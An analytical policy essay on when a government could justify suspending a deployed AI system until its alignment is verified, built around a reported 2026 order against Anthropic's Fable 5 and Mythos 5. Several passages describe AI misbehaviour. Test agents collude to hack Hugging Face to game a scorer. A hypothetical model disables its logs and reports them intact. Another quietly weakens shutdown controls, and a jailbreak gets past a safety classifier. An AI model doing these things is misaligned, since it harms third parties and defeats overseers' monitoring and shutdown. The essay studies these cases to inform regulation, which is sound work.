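# When a government could justify suspending a deployed AI system until its alignment is verified

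## What it means to suspend an AI system

A government suspends an AI system when it orders the system fully or partly out of use but leaves open the possibility of its return. Regulators have long had such powers over aircraft and medicines, but the practice is new for AI. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from the American developer Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A month later, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a model to be turned off.

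Officials might want to suspend an AI system because it has hurt someone, because criminals are exploiting it, or because nobody can tell whether it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals and keeps to the limits people intended, even when nobody is checking. Officials who doubt a system's alignment may want to keep it off until someone has verified it. Since nobody knows how long that will take, their order may have no end date. Such an open-ended order is harder to justify than grounding a fleet of aircraft to check for a known crack.

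### Models, weights and the off switch

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The leading models are networks of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights over an enormous number of examples until its outputs improve, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. After training, the weights hold most of what the developer paid for, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

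*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "system" to mean one or more models together with the parts that make them usable. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A government drafting a suspension order has to choose whether to suspend the system or the model. Suspending one system may leave the same model running in a dozen others, while suspending the model also shuts down the products of other companies that rent it.

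Most leading models run only on computers that the developer controls. Users reach them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Because the weights stay on those computers, the developer can alter or remove the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, for anyone to download. Users were soon downloading it over 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to undo the release.

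A government has only weak options once a model's weights are published. It can press hosting sites to take the files down, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, stops many casual users but not a determined one who finds a copy elsewhere. It also cannot count on a fix reaching users, who choose whether to install updates and can remove any filter that came with the model. An order under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the two July bills, would cover versions that someone makes by modifying the suspended model's weights, and later models that someone trains in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It does not seem to cover a stranger who downloaded the weights last year and runs the model alone at home.

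Some arrangements fall between the two extremes, such as giving access only to vetted researchers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends attention to staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and watches what happens at each step. A government with the power to suspend a model can still do so until the last step, when the developer publishes the weights, but mostly can't afterwards. Theft of the weights would have the same effect, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

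### Deployment, inside and outside the company

Deployment means putting a system into operational use. A developer can deploy a system by releasing it to customers, but also by having its own staff or its other AI systems start working with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone outside the company sees them.

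The internal version may also be more powerful. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them read proprietary code, alter experimental code or launch training runs. A public chatbot can't do these things on the company's servers. Cutting off customers therefore deals with most of the problem if officials fear misuse by strangers, but may leave the most worrying use untouched if they fear that the model will act against its makers' intentions.

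Lawmakers differ on whether using an AI system internally counts as deploying it. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, and the bill separately lists "internal use" among the things the Secretary of Commerce could suspend. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* treats supply "for own use" as one way of putting a system into service. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* interprets that phrase as bringing internal systems under the Act, with a narrow exception for those that exist solely for scientific research and development.

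A broader order may not be better, because engineers cannot find a model's fault or test a repair if they are barred from running it. Under the American bill, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation or development does not count as deploying it, so outside testers could keep working while customers had no access. The bill's definitions contain no matching exception for internal use. A Secretary who also suspended internal use would need to write one into the order, or the developer might have no lawful way to get the suspension lifted.

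### What alignment is, and what it isn't

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its abilities as people intend, or as their values and norms require. They add that these people may be the developer, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. A system that faithfully serves a developer with harmful plans is aligned with that developer and with hardly anyone else, so a government that suspends a system until it is "aligned" has to specify whom it must be aligned with.

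Alignment failed on a small scale in an experiment where researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that stayed in the same spot throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was skilled but had the wrong goal. A much larger case may be the OpenAI model that Roll Call reported broke out of its testing environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, presumably without anyone at OpenAI asking it to.

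A system's ability, meaning what it can do and how well, is separate from what it is inclined to do. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a defender patch them and a thief exploit them. Nobody can tell from its skill which of the two it will help, or whether it will start attacking on its own.

Reliability means doing the intended job consistently. A medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose because its information is a year out of date has failed at its job, but it hasn't pursued a goal of its own.

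Misuse safeguards stop people from using a system for harm, whatever the system's own goals are. For example, a filter might block requests for help with nerve agents. If a user rewords a request and it gets past the filter, the model may do exactly what the user wants, and the failure lies in the filter. Safeguards are harder to classify when developers train the model itself to refuse such requests. The developer meant the model to keep refusing, so a user who talks it out of a refusal has in some sense exposed a fault in its alignment. But the danger still comes from the user, so it makes more sense to count these trained refusals as misuse safeguards.

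These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, sorts harms by the remedies they require. For mistakes, it prescribes ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, since no adversary is looking for the gaps. For misuse, it prescribes checks on whether a model could cause harm, followed by security measures and restrictions on deployment. For misalignment, it starts with good oversight of the model itself.

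Aligning an AI system can increase the risk that people misuse it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that future misaligned general-purpose agents could be catastrophic, but argue that aligned ones would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, though they see no reason in principle why every technique must.

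A government that suspends a model because strangers can get around its filter should let it return when the filter holds. If it demands proof of alignment instead, it punishes the developer for a fault that nobody alleged, and it may release a well-aligned model whose filter can still be bypassed. Misuse and misalignment are easy to conflate because a single legal ground can cover both. The dangers that could justify an order under the FRONTIER Act include a model's help with building a weapon, which is a question of ability and misuse, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user, which is a question of alignment. They also include a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which could be either, depending on whether a person started it.

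### Bans, recalls, licences and pauses

A ban differs from a suspension in that the system is not expected to return to service. An order called a suspension is in effect a ban if no developer could meet its terms.

A recall usually means getting a defective product back from its buyers, but the EU AI Act also uses the term for "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that organisations already have. "Withdrawal" in the Act means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. Neither definition specifies whether the system may come back, so a European authority that temporarily disabled a system would be recalling it in the Act's sense and suspending it in the ordinary sense.

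Unlike refusing a licence, suspending an AI system takes away something people already depend on. A clinic that built its records software on the model would lose that software overnight, even though it had no part in whatever went wrong. But officials considering a suspension can draw on evidence from real use, which a licensing office doesn't have.

A pause on development stops the training of new models but leaves existing ones running, so the developer keeps its income. A developer whose system is suspended may lose that income while continuing to build its successor. One order under the FRONTIER Act could impose both, but each needs its own justification.

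Milder measures exist too. The other July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical means to "throttle, suspend, or shut" down their most powerful systems (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). Throttling slows a system down without removing it. A suspension can also be partial, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or to use without specified safeguards. A model might, for example, keep answering questions but lose its permission to act on other people's computers.

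### Three orders that all look indefinite

People call a suspension indefinite when they don't know what day it will end, which covers three different kinds of order. An open-ended suspension has no end date and no stated conditions for the system's return. A conditional suspension has no end date but ends when the developer meets stated conditions. A renewable suspension lapses after a fixed term unless the government justifies it again.

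Suppose that a company called Halden sells a model called Corvid, which runs other firms' computer systems. In February a customer discovers that Corvid has been switching off the log that records its actions and then reporting the log as intact. A government department orders Corvid off from 1 March. It could word the order in any of these ways:

- Halden shall not offer Corvid to any customer until further notice.
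- Halden shall not offer Corvid to any customer until an independent tester finds that Corvid leaves its logs intact in the trials listed below. The Department shall lift this order within 14 days of that finding.
- Halden shall not offer Corvid to any customer before 30 May. This order then lapses, unless the Department finds, on the facts at that time, that the danger remains.

Suppose Halden's engineers find and repair the fault by 1 April. Under the open-ended wording, the company can ask the Department to lift the order, but it has no test to pass and no date by which to expect an answer. An official who would take the blame for a second incident has every reason to wait. Under the conditional wording, Halden sends Corvid to the tester, and a pass in mid-April would oblige the Department to lift the order by the end of the month. Under the renewable wording, the suspension continues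 for eight weeks despite the repair, until 30 May, when the Department must either show that the danger persists or end the suspension.

If the engineers find nothing and the trials are inconclusive, the open-ended and conditional orders both keep Corvid off, and Halden bears the loss. The renewable order lets Corvid return, and if the fault was real, the next customer it affects bears the loss. The Department, perhaps without noticing, has used wording that sets the burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The right choice depends on how bad the feared harm is. Many people would accept the risk of letting Corvid return if it might tamper with logs at an accounting firm, but they might not if it could do so at a power station.

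Both of the more careful wordings can also end up working like the first. If the Department replaces the listed trials with "until Corvid is verified as aligned" and names no test, Halden learns little more than it would from "until further notice". And if an official may sign the same paragraph every 90 days without looking at the evidence again, that official can keep Corvid off for nearly two years by signing eight times.

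The FRONTIER Act combines the conditional and renewable forms. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has ended. Otherwise, a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". Under those terms, Halden could return Corvid to service in April by passing the trials, or on 30 May if the Department could not support a new finding. But the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a Secretary who kept making the finding could keep a model suspended for years.

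## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government suspended two of Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act did not exist then, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export control law. His order, like the first of the three imagined orders against Corvid, was to apply "until further notice", and it lasted 18 days. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), called the order the US government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

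### Two products built on one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing the most dangerous of those hacking skills.

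The most important safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model when a request or an answer looks harmful. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably innocent, including some routine security work, so a user who got past them would usually get something of little value to an attacker. Anthropic calls this band of extra blocked requests a safety margin, and much of the later dispute was about whether anyone had got beyond it.

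Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, the government ordered access suspended three days after a launch it had approved.

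### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a narrower bypass. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and the matter then reached the White House on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on a call with officials about something else, according to Fortune (2026).

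According to one official in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source remembered a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

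The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone worldwide in less than five hours. Willison (2026) recorded the cutoff in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after Anthropic's own. Willison's script had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and at 9:59 p.m. it got an error message instead of a reply.

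Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to a weaker one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. That is possible, but Anthropic seems to have had no other lawful option that evening. A company that expects such orders could verify its users' nationality in advance, though this would somewhat reduce their privacy.

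### An order with no written way out

Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence through the Commerce Department's ordinary online system. The published accounts of the letter mention no test the models could pass and no repair that would end the restriction. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the requirement would stand until the Department sent another letter revising or rescinding it, so the suspension was open-ended on paper.

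In private, officials were offering something closer to a conditional suspension. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that people familiar with the talks said the government had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with its security concerns. This was better than nothing, but only the government knew what would count as dealing with them. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what the criteria were, who would apply them and how long a decision would take (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Ted Lieu, who signed the letter, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month, so he evidently wanted the government to be able to shut down AI systems even though he disliked how it had used that power here.

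### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a former White House AI chief who now co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He posted it on X the day after the shutdown, as a summary of what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking skills. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, Sacks said, the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls and hoped to lift them as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw.

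Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and then calling a route to that weapon minor. The criticism is fair, because a company that describes its own model as exceptionally dangerous can't be very surprised when officials panic about a gap in its safeguards.

Anthropic disputed the severity of the bypass, saying that the vulnerabilities were simple and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the bypass had reached only the safety margin, the routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution.

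Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts meant for defensive work rather than mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 80 security executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter to Lutnick asking for the controls to end. But *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had shared Amazon's concern. The government has not published the reviewers' findings.

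On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about severity, because it named the models it had compared and anyone with access to them could check. Anthropic also allegedly refused to withdraw the model, which it neither confirmed nor denied in its statements of 12 and 30 June. Both sides' accounts would make sense if it had refused because it considered the bypass trivial.

The underlying disagreement is about what a small bypass means. Officials could reason that if testers found one gap within three days of the launch, hostile states would soon find larger ones. Anthropic had said at the launch that nobody could make a model immune to jailbreaks, and it thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It relied on layers of defence, including monitoring to catch attacks that got through. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no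 leading developer could release anything. That seems right, because every safeguard in the industry has some such weakness. A workable standard would have to depend on how much more harm a bypass lets people do than they already can with other tools.

Sacks's account may also have left out a motive. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order was about foreigners and why it covered Mythos, which had never depended on Fable's filters. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass.

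### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Many people suspected that the order was a punishment, because Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such terms, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

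Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was retaliating against it for its views on AI safety. Courts have since ruled differently under different statutes. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to let the Department exclude Claude under a 2018 procurement law, finding "ample support" for the Department's security concerns. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

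None of this proves that Lutnick was retaliating on Hegseth's behalf, and Sacks denied any connection. But Hegseth responded to the June order by writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move", referring to his decision to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. That is some evidence of retaliation, but a government seeking revenge might not have settled within three weeks.

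Lutnick published neither a threshold nor evidence that Fable 5 had crossed one, so outsiders could not check whether rival models had crossed it too. As a result, they could not tell whether the order was honest.

### How using a chatbot became an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules and can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export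 Controls Directive”* (2026).

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave this finding some factual basis. But it calls the order's licence requirement unprecedented because it covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

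The second power, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It might support a broader order, since it concerns the technology rather than the buyer. An export control expert told Reuters that the Department had never used it before. The House members pointed out that § 4817 separately requires consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and asked whether Lutnick had done so.

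Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave part of the answer when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He explained that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications but needn't sign off on "is informed" letters. His explanation covers the first power but doesn't obviously answer the House members' question about the second.

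Kessler also denied that the order was based on Jassy's phone call and said it came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department's AI testing body.

Both powers apply only if something has been exported, and this is the weakest part of the theory. Anthropic's weights stayed on servers it controlled. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company in San Francisco that releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its own office is treated as exporting it to India. That rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but ordinary users only get answers to their questions and never see the weights or the code.

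BIS itself had long treated remote use of software as not being an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which people can use software over the internet without triggering an export, as long as they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters presumably thought existing law didn't cover it.

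The government could make two replies. The first is that users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should count as one.

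The other reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that the model's answers are themselves the controlled technology. Regulators define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument is stronger because the user does receive the answer. However, Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone build. It also restricted the models as a whole, even though most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with cyberweapons.

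So the legal case was strongest against Anthropic's own foreign engineers and weakest against the public. A government worried about misuse would want nearly the reverse. Rozenshtein noted that a control on the weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff, even for Mythos 5, until 26 June.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in Washington to have the order vacated (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the export control statute.

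Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to vacate. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims, and it is unclear whether the suit is still pending. A government that suspends a model briefly and then settles with the developer may never have to defend its legal theory, and customers who lost money during the suspension have no part in the settlement. When Kessler was asked in July what would make the next developer cooperate voluntarily, he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

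### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, under the new letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

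On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of a government body's opinion, so it deserves some caution. If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the Department had shut down a product worldwide over a defect that its own testers seem to have considered small.

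The classifier may not have been the deciding factor in the withdrawal, either. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and Baran, Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of diversion risk and three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list went further, offering officials early access to test its most capable new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

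Most of these are sensible things for an AI company to do, but a promise about future models doesn't fix Fable 5. When an order has no written release condition, the government can keep a product off the market while it negotiates for things unrelated to the original fault, and outsiders can't tell whether it has done so. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that he set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

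Five Democratic senators made a broader complaint in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They accepted that officials may have been responding to a real danger, but worried that customers who can't predict when the US government will switch off an American model will choose a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. A share price is weak evidence of what customers will do, but a hospital or bank choosing a supplier would be foolish to ignore what happened to Fable's users.

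The order can be defended because it worked quickly. Officials had a report of a hole in the safeguards around a very capable hacking tool. They had no statute written for the purpose, and by their account Anthropic wouldn't act. Within three weeks Anthropic had closed the hole. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Even Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though it wants a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

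### A better filter on the same model

All known tests by the two sides concerned a misuse safeguard. Neither Sacks nor Lutnick is on record suggesting that the model had goals of its own, and nobody announced a test of whether it did.

The sequence in which the products returned suggests that officials were worried about misuse by users rather than the model's alignment. Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and runs on the same underlying model. A vetted company that defends power grids is unlikely to use the model for crime. But if officials had feared that the model itself might act against its users, restoring Mythos 5 first would have been a strange choice, because it put the suspect model, with fewer restraints, next to the systems that most need protecting.

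The repair was also easier to check than a repair to a model's goals would be. Amazon had supplied a specific technique that made the safeguards fail, so testers could try it repeatedly against the new classifier and count how often it worked. The result is little evidence about undiscovered techniques, and none about what the model does when no user is trying to misuse it. In OpenAI's July break-in, no user was trying to extract hacking help, so a classifier that detects such attempts would not have been triggered.

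The settlement also did not plainly provide for alignment tests later. Anthropic promised officials early access to evaluate its models' capabilities and try to break their guardrails. The vaguer commitment to work on "protocols and standards" might one day include alignment tests, but Lutnick did not elaborate.

If Lutnick had instead ordered Fable 5 suspended until someone verified that it was aligned, Anthropic could have trained the same classifier and blocked Amazon's technique every time without getting any closer to restoring the model.

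## What a government would have to show

To keep an AI system off until someone has verified that it is aligned, a government would have to defend five claims:

1. There is credible evidence that the system's own conduct could cause grave harm.
2. Suspending the system would lower that risk.
3. No milder measure would lower it enough.
4. The harm that the suspension would probably prevent outweighs the loss to people who rely on the system.
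5. Verification can settle the doubt, although nobody can say in advance when.

Three imaginary systems make the claims easier to judge. System A controls a regional power grid. One winter night it cut power to a city for nine hours. Forty people died, and nobody knows why the system did it. System B writes software for thousands of companies. It has harmed nobody, but reviewers have found several hundred programs in which it quietly weakened the controls that let people switch it off. Its developer never asked it to do this. System C is an aligned chatbot, but some users have found a way to word requests that gets hacking instructions past its filter.

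### Is the system itself the danger?

The case against System C fails here because the danger comes from its users. As with Fable 5, officials should ask for a better filter.

System A has done terrible harm, but it may not have been pursuing a goal of its own. A faulty sensor may have fed it false readings, in which case the sensor needs to be replaced. Officials can act before they know the cause, because the same thing could happen tomorrow night. But they need evidence that System A issued the fatal command, rather than a person or another machine.

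System B is a harder case because strange behaviour is common. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), current leading models engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way nobody intended. If every sign of an unintended goal justified a suspension, a minister could switch off every leading model on the market. The evidence should therefore concern the specific system, show a repeated pattern, and involve conduct that would be dangerous given what the system can access. Weakening off switches in hundreds of companies' software meets that standard, but a chatbot telling a user that it wants to be free does not.

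The developer might answer that System B passed its safety tests before release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) explains why those tests could miss dangers. Users connect a released model to tools and other systems that testers didn't try, and they find new ways to increase its capabilities. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

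The nearest real case to System B is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. These models had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway. A few agents refused to take part.

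This is stronger evidence than anyone has against System B, since the agents actually got into another company's systems and took some private data. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and called the incident a "warning shot". But the agents were only trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

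That should not be very reassuring, because a model that will hack a stranger's company for a better mark is a danger to anyone who gives it a task it can't do. A government deciding whether to suspend a system should care more about what the system will do to reach its goals than about how sinister those goals are. A statute might use a different standard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), for example, would exclude incidents that occur within structured testing, where this one began.

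### Would switching it off help?

A suspension does little good if the danger moves elsewhere. If System C is suspended, a criminal who wants hacking instructions will try another chatbot, whose filter may be worse. But a company that replaces System B with another coding assistant avoids the fault, unless the replacement has it too. It could, if its developer used similar training methods or trained it on System B's outputs. Officials should therefore test the likely substitutes for System B before they issue the order, or very soon afterwards.

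A system may also be dangerous while only its developer is running it. In the OpenAI incident, an order that only cut off customers would have prevented nothing, because the agents were all running in OpenAI's own tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Greenblatt estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of it.

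OpenAI's own response affected its internal work, and customers kept access to its products throughout. The company quarantined the research model's weights. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that it also stopped some training. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Discussing the order against Anthropic in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner noted that someone inside a company can misuse a model the public has never seen, and that such a model can leak to adversaries. She would prefer regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter.

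An order against System B should therefore also cover its developer's ordinary internal use of the system, and exempt only the people investigating the fault. Otherwise the developer could use System B to write the company's code, perhaps including code for System B's successor, on the computers that customers were no longer using.

### Would something milder do?

O'Brien and colleagues list what a developer can do to a released model short of switching it off. The developer can block certain users or serve only approved ones, and cap how many requests the model answers in an hour. It can also prohibit particular uses and remove some of the model's abilities, such as browsing the web or setting itself new tasks. The AI Kill Switch Act adds the option of moving customers back to an earlier version.

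These measures work well together. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, people use a company's model in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company caps hourly requests for all users except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the cap months later, once it has identified the people responsible.

System A looks like a good candidate for this treatment. Engineers could take over the decisions about cutting off power and leave System A to forecast demand. If it behaved strangely again, the result would be a bad forecast instead of a blackout. System C could serve only approved users until its developer has repaired the filter. A temporary complete shutdown could still be right if attackers were getting past the filter faster than the developer could repair it, as happens in another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios.

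A restriction may not hold against System B, because System B weakens controls. Its developer could forbid it to edit shutdown controls and could have other software check its work, but it might get around these measures, as OpenAI's agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them.

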